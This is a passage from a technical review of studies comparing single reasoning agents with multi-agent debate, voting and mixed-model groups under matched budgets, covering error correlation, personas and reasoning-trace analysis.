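The two methods are identical for the first six calls, which make up the debate's opening round. After that, accuracy rose more slowly in the debate. Wang and colleagues also found that the GPT-3.5 debaters' answers became less varied with each round. This probably explains part of the slower rise, since copied answers weaken the final vote.

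### How Tran and Kiela divided the budget

These early studies used models that were not trained to reason at length. Tran and Kiela tested four models that were: Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They limited thinking tokens instead of calls. They used FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of "multi-hop" questions, which require a model to combine several facts. They kept only the 1,175 MuSiQue questions that need four facts. The printed prompts include no documents, so the models apparently had to recall the facts.

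The single agent could use the whole budget of $B$ thinking tokens in one call. The five multi-agent designs split it:

- Sequential: a planner breaks the question into $k$ steps, and $k$ workers do one step each, in order, with $B/k$ tokens and the results of earlier steps. An aggregator gives the final answer.
- Subtask-parallel: a planner writes independent subtasks, workers with equal shares of the budget solve them at the same time, and an aggregator combines the results.
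- Parallel roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic get $B/4$ tokens each, and an aggregator combines their output.
- Debate: two agents answer, each then criticises and improves the other's answer, and a judge picks one of the results. The answering and criticising roles have equal shares.
- Ensemble: several workers with equal shares answer independently, and a judge picks the best answer.

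With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the sceptic gets 250 and the single agent gets all 1,000. Tran and Kiela tried to keep planners and aggregators from adding much to the total.

Two details may have limited the groups' performance. The debaters output only a final answer, so each critic sees the other's conclusion without the argument for it. The ensemble uses a judge instead of self-consistency's vote, so the study has no voting baseline. It can show whether one chain of thought matches these five group designs, but not whether voting would beat both the single chain and the groups.

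A language model graded each answer against the correct one. The main text calls the grader a separate model, but the appendix says each model graded its own answers.

### Accuracy at each budget

The table shows average accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions, in percent. (The paper's averages for subtasks and ensemble at 100 tokens don't quite match its individual scores, so those two are recalculated here.)

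| Thinking-token budget | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Single agent, "longer thinking" | 33.7 | 36.6 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 42.5 | 42.4 |
| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Subtask-parallel | 31.8 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| Parallel roles | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
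| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 27.7 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 42.0 |

Debate led the single agent by 8 points at 100 tokens but trailed it at every larger budget, by 3 points at 1,000 tokens and by less than 1 point at 10,000. Tran and Kiela discount the smallest budget because 100 tokens is too few for useful reasoning.

Debate's lead at 100 tokens also deserves less weight because it was large only on the models where the cap was inexact. It averaged 2.2 points on the two open models, which had an exact cap, and 13.8 points on the two Gemini models. Google's documentation describes the thinking budget as a guide, and Gemini's token use didn't match it. In the most extreme case, Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, debate beat the single agent by 64.9% to 36.8%, but the debate used 317 thinking tokens and the single agent used 84, according to the reported counts.

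At the largest budgets, the single agent and the debate had the same token limit but used different amounts of it. With up to 10,000 tokens available on MuSiQue, Qwen used 1,462 as a single agent and 4,465 in a debate, and DeepSeek used 724 and 2,506. Debate nearly caught up on average, but it used about three times as many tokens on these models. The single agent's result is more impressive because it stopped early and was still slightly ahead.

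The averages combine opposite results from different models. At 10,000 tokens, debate scored lower than the single agent on both sets of questions with Qwen and DeepSeek, by 1.2 to 5.7 points. With the Gemini models, it scored higher on both sets, by 0.5 to 3.0 points. Debate's clearest advantage at a usable budget was on MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, where it scored 47.0% (95% confidence interval 45.3 to 48.2) and the single agent scored 41.9% (41.0 to 42.5). Tran and Kiela conclude that the single agent is best or tied at every budget above 100 tokens, but in this case that is true only of the "longer thinking" version of the single agent, which scored 45.5%.

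The confidence intervals look too narrow. For Qwen alone on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, the paper reports 26.0% with an interval from 26.0 to 27.1. With 1,175 questions, sampling error should give a margin of about 2.5 points on either side. Whether two intervals overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether the difference between the results is real.

Counts of individual questions are more reliable, and the paper gives them for the single agent and the sequential group on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the group got wrong, and the group correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. With Qwen, the counts were 96 and 60. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

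The paper's error analysis suggests why the sequential group did worse than the single agent. On Gemini, the group's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's. This sometimes led the group to an answer that the single agent missed, but its reasoning also strayed from the question more. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the group wrote the correct answer in its reasoning but left it out of the final answer. The single agent made the same mistake in 9 of the 72 questions that only the group got right.

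The single agent's lead over the sequential group nearly disappeared when Tran and Kiela removed the budget and ran five versions of Gemini on MuSiQue. The lead was 3.9 points with Gemini 2 Flash and 0.3 points or less with the other four.

### What Gemini's token counts measure

The Gemini results are harder to interpret because researchers can't observe how much these models think. When Tran and Kiela requested 10,000 thinking tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, Google's interface reported an average of 1,687 for the single agent. The thinking text it returned had only 251 words, or roughly 359 tokens. When the requested budget increased from 1,000 to 10,000, the reported count rose from 637 to 1,687, but the visible text barely grew. The reported count may include reasoning that the interface doesn't show.

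Tran and Kiela therefore compared setups with the same requested budget, the only quantity they could control, but this doesn't equalise actual use. With 10,000 tokens requested on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported thinking tokens were 1,522 for the single agent and 6,615 for the debate. Debate's 3-point lead there could come from the exchange of answers or from four times as much thinking.

### Asking one agent for several interpretations

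The "longer thinking" variant is the closest the study comes to multi-perspective prompting. It has no personas, but the single agent must analyse the question "from multiple perspectives", identify ambiguities, propose at least two interpretations, evaluate them, and answer according to the most likely one. Tran and Kiela introduced it because Gemini seemed to stop thinking well before it reached its budget.

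The table shows how many percentage points the variant added to or subtracted from the standard single agent's accuracy.

| Model and questions | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, FRAMES | +0.4 | −2.0 | −1.7 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| Qwen, MuSiQue | +1.0 | −3.7 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek, FRAMES | +0.9 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
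| DeepSeek, MuSiQue | +2.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Gemini Flash, FRAMES | +9.4 | −2.8 | −6.7 | −1.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Gemini Flash, MuSiQue | +8.9 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +3.5 | +2.0 | +3.1 |
| Gemini Pro, FRAMES | +8.3 | −15.0 | −7.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini Pro, MuSiQue | +6.5 | +3.2 | +0.1 | +3.7 | +3.6 | +0.8 |

Above 100 tokens, the benefit comes largely from Gemini's results on MuSiQue, although Tran and Kiela describe it as mainly a Gemini effect. On FRAMES, the same instructions made both Gemini models worse at medium budgets, perhaps because listing interpretations left too few tokens for the answer. Qwen did worse with the instructions on both datasets at every budget above 100 tokens.

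With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the variant also beat all five multi-agent designs at every budget. At budgets of 1,000 tokens or more, its reported thinking was shorter than the debate's. This is one of the few cases in which a single agent told to consider several perspectives beat a group on a roughly equal budget. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beat the variant on MuSiQue at five of the six budgets.

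The variant's gains over the standard prompt may come from longer thinking. At the largest budget on MuSiQue, Gemini Flash's reported thinking tokens rose from 1,687 with the standard prompt to 3,000 with the variant. Qwen used slightly fewer tokens with the variant and didn't improve. But Gemini Flash also thought much longer with the variant on FRAMES and didn't improve, so length can't be the whole explanation. A useful control would be a prompt that makes the model think equally long without mentioning interpretations.

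### Damaged reasoning and reworded questions

Tran and Kiela predicted that groups catch up with a single agent when it uses its context badly. To test this, they let Qwen write its reasoning, damaged the text, and had the model answer from the damaged version. They compared the single agent with the sequential group on MuSiQue, with a budget of 1,000 tokens.

| Damage to the reasoning text | Single agent | Sequential |
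|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 50% masked | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 50% deleted | 21.6% | 21.9% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 distracting sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The group matched the single agent when about half the text was masked or deleted, and outperformed it when 70% was masked or replaced. This happened because the single agent's accuracy fell while the group's stayed between about 21% and 23%. The group may have been protected because each worker writes a fresh result after the damage and passes it on intact.

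Even the largest lead, 2.5 points with 70% replaced, is only about 1.5 standard errors. The experiment also damaged only the model's own reasoning, not the question, so it provides little evidence about the more common problem of a model overlooking a passage in a long document.

Tran and Kiela also reworded the MuSiQue questions to test whether the results depended on the original wording, which the models might have seen in training. A simple program swapped stock phrases, such as "founded" for "established", and Gemini 2.5 Flash separately rewrote each question completely while keeping its meaning. The single agent beat the sequential group by 2.5 to 6.0 points with every wording, on both Qwen and Gemini Flash and at both budgets tested.

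The light changes lowered the single agent's scores slightly, while the full rewrites raised Gemini Flash's score from 33.1% to 35.8% at 1,000 tokens. Tran and Kiela take this as a sign that the models had memorised the original questions, but memorisation would normally make questions easier to answer in their original wording. A more natural explanation is that the rewritten questions were clearer.

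### Time and reading

A thinking-token budget doesn't measure how long a user waits. Four parallel roles with 250 tokens each can finish reasoning in about a quarter of the time one agent needs to write 1,000 tokens, though the aggregator then adds some delay. A group with slightly lower accuracy could therefore be the better choice when speed matters. The budget also leaves out the tokens that agents read, and this omission favors groups.

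Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, count both reading and thinking. Each agent has a window of $W$ tokens for everything. If the question takes $q$ tokens, each message $m$, and fixed overhead $c$, an agent in a group of $n$ has

$$g = W - q - (n-1)m - c$$

tokens left for its own reasoning. With a window of 2,000, a question of 200 and messages of 300, and ignoring the overhead, an agent in a group of three has 1,200 tokens left to think. In a group of six it has only 300. An independent sample has 1,800 however many others there are.

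Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations of context window size and group size, across five open models and four reasoning tasks. Debate was significantly better in 0.5%. The gap was largest with small windows and almost disappeared with large ones, so it seems to come mostly from debate leaving less room for reasoning. These results give little reason to expect communication to hurt when context is plentiful.

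### Equal-budget studies that favor groups

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine published studies, including Tran and Kiela's. Groups of agents had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared against a baseline with several samples. Against baselines with several samples or a matched resource, groups scored 4.2 points lower on average. The deficit was 1.2 points where the original researchers had matched a resource. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of multi-agent claims, so these averages don't represent the whole field.

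The exception among the nine was Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. Besides voting and debate, they tried mixture-of-agents. In this method several copies answer, a second layer of copies reads all the answers and writes improved ones, and so on until a last copy writes the final answer. With up to about 20 times the computation of one chain of thought, the best scores were:

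| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 1 answer | 64.3% |
| Vote | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Voting had levelled off by about ten samples, so a larger vote would probably not have closed the gap. But each score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, which is larger than either group method's lead over voting. Picking the best of many configurations on the same questions also tends to exaggerate small leads, especially for methods with more settings to vary. Wunderlich and colleagues saw similar patterns on a second benchmark and with a smaller model, which makes chance a less likely explanation. They didn't test reasoning models.

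Their measure of computation makes debate look more efficient than a token count does, because they estimate running time, and a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one. With their formulas and hardware, writing a token takes about 12 times as long as reading one. By this measure, the three-by-three debate in the token-count example is equivalent to about 10 samples, compared with 16 by token count. Part of the disagreement between studies may therefore come from how much weight they give to reading.

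Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, which used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, had the opposite result. Five agents debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. Voting over 16 samples scored 58.1% and used 13,982 tokens per question. Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points lower than voting at equal tokens, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 11.8 points.

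That experiment also included a placebo debate, in which the code replaced each peer's message with one about a different question. It scored 55.0%, 1.7 points less than the real debate. With 250 questions, a difference that small could easily be chance, so the result is not clear evidence that the content of the messages helped.

Other equal-budget results are also mixed. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate among open models slightly beat voting on average, but losses offset many of its wins. On tasks with tools, *EvoMAS* (2026) reports a clear advantage for multi-agent systems in fixing software at equal token budgets, while Dylan and colleagues found no significant difference in a simulated household when both approaches made the same number of model calls.

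## Whether different models add what one model cannot

Most of the groups discussed so far consisted of copies of one model. Copies have the same knowledge and tend to fail on the same questions, which limits what they can gain from each other. Two different models may fail on different questions, and one model can't reproduce that by playing several roles. If any kind of group has a lasting advantage over a single agent, it is most likely one that mixes different models.

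### Error correlation and effective team size

A majority vote can be more accurate than its voters only if they make different mistakes. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 60% of the time when all five are always right or wrong together.

Error correlation measures where a real group falls between these cases. If each agent is right with probability $p$, and any two agents are both right with probability $p_{\text{both}}$, the correlation is

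$$\rho = \frac{p_{\text{both}} - p^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

The correlation $\rho$ between two agents' correctness is 0 if the agents are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. If each agent is right 60% of the time and both are right 48% of the time, $\rho$ is 0.5.

For $N$ such agents, the share that answers correctly has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big).$$

For a group of $n$ independent agents, the variance would be $p(1-p)/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective team size:

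$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

At a correlation of 0.5, five agents are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. The effective size cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 here.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applied this formula from survey statistics to groups of language models. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann's early twentieth-century finding that people pulling a rope together each contribute less as the group grows. In one experiment, five copies of a model answered 724 difficult four-option questions from MMLU, debated, and answered again. The paper's setup describes two rounds of revision, but its appendix mentions one.

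| Model | Accuracy of one agent | Agreement before debate | Agreement after debate | Effective size after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.6% | about 0.96 | 0.911 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 87.2% | about 0.91 | 0.983 | 1.02 |

Agreement is the share of pairs of agents that gave the same answer. The effective sizes in the table come from a related measure, $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the group's answers to a question. A unanimous group has an effective size of 1, and a group split four to one has an effective size of 1.65. Putting the agreement rates into the formula gives slightly lower values than those in the table, 1.08 and 1.01.

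By either measure, five debating copies provided hardly more variety than one. But agents can agree without sharing errors, since two agents that are always right also always agree. The reasoning model's smaller effective size is therefore partly a result of its accuracy, and doesn't show that its errors are more alike. For Qwen2.5-7B, Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured the correlation between correct answers directly, and found that with 30 agents it was 0.92 after debate, which corresponds to an effective size of 1.08. Some of this correlation arises because certain questions are hard for every copy.

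Copies of Qwen2.5-7B agreed on about 96% of pairs before they read each other's answers, so debate wasn't the main cause of their uniformity. The experiment used little randomness in choosing words, and the prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so the copies had little chance to reach different answers by different routes. Debate did increase agreement between copies of the reasoning model. Their agreement rose from about 0.91 to 0.983 when they read each other's answers, but only to 0.920 when each copy reread its own.

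More variety doesn't guarantee more accuracy either. On hard maths problems, 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B had an effective size of 1.79 after debate and 6.10 after reviewing their own answers, but most of the extra variety consisted of different wrong numbers. The vote was 26.4% accurate after debate and 28.2% after self-review, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Whether personas make copies differ

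Giving each copy a different persona is an easy way to try to make a group more diverse. Ferreira and colleagues tested this on the 23 small models they had used to compare debate with voting. They wrote 50 unusual personas, including a pirate captain and a Soviet-era bureaucrat. For each model, they turned the descriptions into vectors using the model's internal representations. They then chose the three personas that the model represented as most different from one another, which were the three whose vectors spanned the largest volume.

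Three agents then debated with these personas. Broken down by type of question, the 23 models' average scores were as follows, in percent:

| Questions | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine samples | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| Grade-school maths | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
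| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 | 81.9 |

Personas removed more than half of debate's advantage over a single answer. The arithmetic scores provide little evidence about this, because 13 of the 23 models scored 100% alone and seven more scored at least 96%. The arithmetic average was lower with personas than for single answers only because Ministral-3-8B fell from 98% to 54%. Without that model, it would have been slightly higher. Ministral also fell from 61% to 39% on common sense, although ordinary debate raised its score to 72%. Phi-4 rose from 72% alone to 93% with personas on arithmetic, so the effect of personas on a given model is hard to predict.

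To find out whether the losses came from too much variety or from the personas themselves, Ferreira and colleagues tested 11 trios of personas per model, ranging from nearly identical personas to the most different ones. The nearly identical trios scored 4.3 points lower than debate without personas on grade-school maths, 4.2 lower on MMLU and 7.3 lower on common sense. More varied trios did about as well or slightly better. Most of the loss therefore came from having a persona at all, and the loss tended to be smaller in more capable models.

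The same experiment gives the most direct evidence on whether personas create real diversity. Within each model, agents with very different personas disagreed in their first answers about as often as agents with nearly identical ones (the average rank correlation was −0.01).

Ferreira and colleagues chose personas for their differences rather than their relevance, including a pirate captain with no obvious expertise in grade-school maths. SPP's task-specific experts might do less harm. But each agent in their study had its own context, and personas in a single output would probably be even less independent than those agents.

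### What happened when researchers mixed models

ReConcile (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) was an early attempt to use real differences between models. Different models discuss a question in a "round table" and then vote, with confident answers given more weight. Its results are now mainly of historical interest because the models of 2023 were much weaker. Ferreira and colleagues cite it and the work of Zhang and colleagues as evidence for mixing models, which they describe as the explanation of debate's gains with the most consistently positive evidence.

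Zhang and colleagues, who found in their comparison of debate methods that debate rarely beat chain of thought, also tested groups that mixed two models. For each agent response, the code chose GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random. The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks, in percent.

| Debate method | GPT-4o mini only | Llama only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' debate | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 |
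| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |

For three of the four methods, the mixed group beat both single-model groups. The gain came mainly from questions that only one of the single-model groups had solved, which is where different knowledge should help.

All four mixed groups also beat the chain-of-thought average across the two models, 72.5, but they all scored below GPT-4o mini alone, which averaged 77.0 with chain of thought. On the seven benchmarks that allow voting, a vote among GPT-4o mini's chains of thought averaged 80.4, and the best mixed debate averaged 80.0. Du and colleagues' debate and ChatEval didn't use chain-of-thought prompts, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. Still, mixing models improved debate but didn't make it better than the stronger model with a simple prompt.

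In a more demanding test of mixed debate, Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine samples from the same three models. Voting averaged 89.4% and debate 88.4%, a difference with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 1.6 points. Mixed teams overturned a wrong initial majority more often than teams of copies (64% of the time versus 43%), but voting used the models' differences at least as well. Debate significantly beat voting in one case, by 2.8 points on MMLU, with five-agent teams of four different models plus a second copy of the weakest.

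Pooling weaker models sometimes produced large gains. In 19 combinations of team and benchmark, a debate among weak or middling models beat the best member's single answer by at least 10 points. In those cases, debate gained 13.5 points on average and voting gained 16.4. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend pooling votes from several small models. But the best member answered only once, while the vote had nine samples. On MMLU and common sense, a nine-sample vote by one model raised accuracy by 7 to 8 points on average. Comparing the mixed vote with nine samples from the best member would show how much of the gain came from mixing.

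Mixing models makes answers more varied, though often not by much. When Bertalanič and Fortuna put equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents into a group of 30, the effective size after debate rose from 1.12 to 1.34 on difficult MMLU questions and from 1.79 to 2.25 on hard maths. On the MMLU questions, agents from different families still gave the same answer in 83% of pairs, compared with 88% for agents from the same family. The mixed group was more accurate than the Qwen group on maths (32.0% against 26.4%) but less accurate on MMLU (44.5% against 57.9%). The two groups answered different sets of questions, so their accuracies are only roughly comparable.

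In a pilot study in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues let the search method AFlow assign each role in a workflow to either GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table compares the resulting mixed workflow with the better of the two AFlow workflows that used only one of these models, and with the best single-model workflow of any kind.

| Benchmark | Mixed AFlow | Better single-model AFlow | Best single-model workflow |
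|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 90.8 | 92.1 |
| MBPP | 80.0 | 83.6 | 84.4 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| MATH | 55.7 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| HotpotQA | 75.1 | 74.6 | 74.7 |
| DROP | 85.5 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

The mixed workflow did worse on three benchmarks, tied on one, and led by less than half a point on the other two. The last column slightly favours the single models because it takes the highest of several results for each benchmark. The mixed workflow averaged 79.5 over all six, compared with 79.6 for AFlow with Claude alone and 78.9 for AFlow with GPT-4o mini alone. Xu and colleagues point out that the search didn't fully optimise the mixed workflow, and they expect better-designed ones to be useful. Their result shows that giving a search method access to two models isn't enough to make the best use of both.

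### Variety and the quality of the members

Adding a different model often means adding a worse one. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, with completely independent mistakes. The majority is right when the strong model and at least one weak one are right, or when both weak ones are right and the strong one is wrong:

$$0.8\,(1 - 0.4^2) + 0.2\,(0.6^2) = 0.744.$$

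The vote is less accurate than the strong model alone, even though the models' errors are uncorrelated. A majority vote among three independent models that are each 80% accurate would be 89.6% accurate.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. Their alternative to the original mixture-of-agents, called Self-MoA, combines several responses from the strongest model. The original, described in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), combines responses from different models.

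On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 judges how often a system's responses are better than reference responses, with a correction for length. A mixture of six open models won 59.1% of the time. When all six responses came from the strongest of these models, WizardLM-2-8x22B, and were combined in the same way, the win rate was 65.7%. A single response from that model won 53.1% of the time. Including the five weaker models therefore made the mixture worse. The result does not show that one model was enough, because a different model, Qwen1.5-110B, combined the responses in both setups.

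A second experiment used three small models that specialised in general knowledge, code and maths. Self-MoA, with the right specialist for each benchmark, beat all 13 mixtures:

| Benchmark | One answer from the specialist | Best mixture | Self-MoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (corrected version) | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| CRUX (reasoning about code) | 49.5 | 47.0 | 52.6 |
| MATH | 69.6 | 67.6 | 69.8 |

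Here the same specialist generated and combined the responses for each benchmark. Self-MoA's main advantage was that Li and colleagues knew in advance which specialist to use. They also built a task in which each model was best at one part. Two mixtures beat Self-MoA on it by only 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points.

Across more than 200 experiments, higher-quality responses and more varied responses were both associated with better results. The best results usually came from responses with high quality and fairly low variety. The models are from 2024 or earlier, but the trade-off doesn't depend on their age.

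### Models from different companies share mistakes

Mixing models would be more useful if those from different companies had independent weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who studied the scaling of agent systems.) For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both had answered wrongly.

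Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, but on Helm the difference was only about 2 percentage points after controlling for accuracy. Accuracy mattered much more. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their predicted agreement on wrong answers was about 13.5 points higher. Choosing a second strong model from another company therefore does little to ensure that the two make different mistakes.

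These figures probably overstate how much the models share real misconceptions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independent reasoners would agree more often than random guessers. The answer key can also be wrong, which is why Li and colleagues used a corrected version of MMLU. If two models give the right answer to a question with a wrong key, their agreement counts as a shared mistake. This would affect accurate models most, since they have fewer real errors.

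*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement on legal questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The study attributes the vote's lower score to shared errors, but weaker members can also lower a vote's accuracy, as the example with accuracies of 80%, 60% and 60% showed.

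At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the study interprets as knowledge that the group has but a vote can't recover. But 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer about 98.7% of the time, so the figure is weaker evidence of such knowledge than it seems.

### When a second model has something to add

Tran and Kiela's information argument assumes that the writer of a message has no information about the answer beyond what the single agent can already use. A second model can break this assumption because it may have learned facts in training that the first model did not. Suppose the answer to a question is a song title that appeared only in the second model's training data. The first model might guess the title, but no persona can help it recall the title. SPP's "Jay Chou Fan" persona worked because GPT-4 had already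 learned the song title.

A second model can also help if the first makes the same mistake in almost every sample, since a larger vote wouldn't correct it. But the first model may still have the necessary ability, and a worked example or a clearer description of the task might fix the mistake, as happened with GPT-3.5 on logic questions. To show that the second model contributed something new, a mixed group should beat the stronger model with a good prompt and the same number of samples. The mixed debates of Zhang and colleagues didn't meet that standard, and the two mixtures that beat Self-MoA did so by less than half a point.

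The group also has to recognise which model is right. If one model nearly always gives the wrong answer and the other nearly always gives the right one, a vote with equal numbers of samples from each will be nearly tied. A third model could break the tie, but it might share the first one's mistake. Running a program or checking a source would be more reliable. If a user already knows which model is better at a subject, it's simpler to send the question to that model alone, as Li and colleagues did with their specialists. The second model then contributes its knowledge without any discussion between the models.

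## Evidence from reasoning traces, steering and training

The comparisons so far measured final answers, so they can show that one model ties with a group but not why. One possible explanation is that reasoning models already hold something like a group discussion in their reasoning, without a prompt such as SPP's that asks for one. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues for this view. (These are not the Kim and colleagues who studied the scaling of agent systems, or those who studied correlated errors.) The paper calls the pattern a "society of thought" and claims that it makes reasoning models more accurate, beyond the effect of longer reasoning.

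### Conversation in reasoning traces

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, maths, science and instruction-following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models, including their closest relatives, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B. Gemini 2.5 Pro then counted instances of four "conversational behaviours" in each trace. The table shows how many percentage points more likely each reasoning model was than its relative to show a behaviour more than once.

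| Behaviour | Typical sign | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | "What if...?" followed by an answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | A move to a different idea or approach | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | "Wait, that can't be right" | – | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | "Combining these insights" | +19.1 | +34.4 |

(The paper's text doesn't list conflict among the significant differences for DeepSeek-R1.)

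These figures compare models on the same problems and adjust for trace length, since a longer trace has more room for any behaviour. The adjustment assumes a simple relationship between each behaviour and the logarithm of length, so it may not fully remove the effect of length if the reasoning models wrote far more than the others.

In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene", then considered several other possibilities. DeepSeek-V3 worked through the same problem without questioning anything and got it wrong. The behaviours were also more common on harder problems. The LessWrong forum review *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* estimates from the paper's charts that problems where the behaviours appeared averaged 3.6 in difficulty on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.3 for the rest.

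Gemini's labels for the reasoning traces agreed fairly well with those of GPT-5.2 and a human rater. Its agreement with the human ranged from 0.63 for questions and answers to 0.86 for conflict, where 1 is perfect agreement.

It's less clear that the traces contain several voices. Kim and colleagues also asked Gemini to count the distinct perspectives in each trace and assign every passage to one of them. By the LessWrong review's estimate, Gemini found an average of 2.9 perspectives in the reasoning models' traces and 1.4 in the others. Kim and colleagues tested this method on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86). Gemini assigned 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

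But every transcript had at least two speakers, so we can't tell from this test how many speakers Gemini would find in the notes of one person who keeps changing her mind. A reasoning trace may be more like those notes than like a debate.

The definitions have a similar problem. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, and trying another approach counts as a perspective shift, but one person correcting a calculation does both. Kim and colleagues separately count "backtracking", which means realising that an approach won't work and going back to try another. It's hard to see how a trace could contain backtracking without a perspective shift.

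They also estimated that a little over 20% of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy could be due to social behaviours, which include the four in the table and roles such as agreeing and disagreeing. That figure includes any effect that works through checking and backtracking. Yet in the abstract they write that these behaviours "account for the accuracy advantage".

### Steering one feature

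Conversation and accuracy could be correlated because training a model to reason increases both. To look for a causal effect, Kim and colleagues changed a model's internal activity while it was writing.

A language model represents the text at each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer before it picks the next token. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

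$$h_t \approx b + \sum_i f_i(t)\, d_i.$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $b$ is a constant, and $d_i$ is one of the patterns, called a feature. The number $f_i(t)$ measures how active the feature is at that token. Training keeps most of these numbers at zero, so only a few features are active at each token. Researchers guess what a feature represents by looking at the texts where it's most active.

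Steering means adding a chosen feature to the activations as the model writes:

$$h'_t = h_t + s\, d_i.$$

A positive strength $s$ makes the model behave as if the feature were more active, and a negative one does the opposite.

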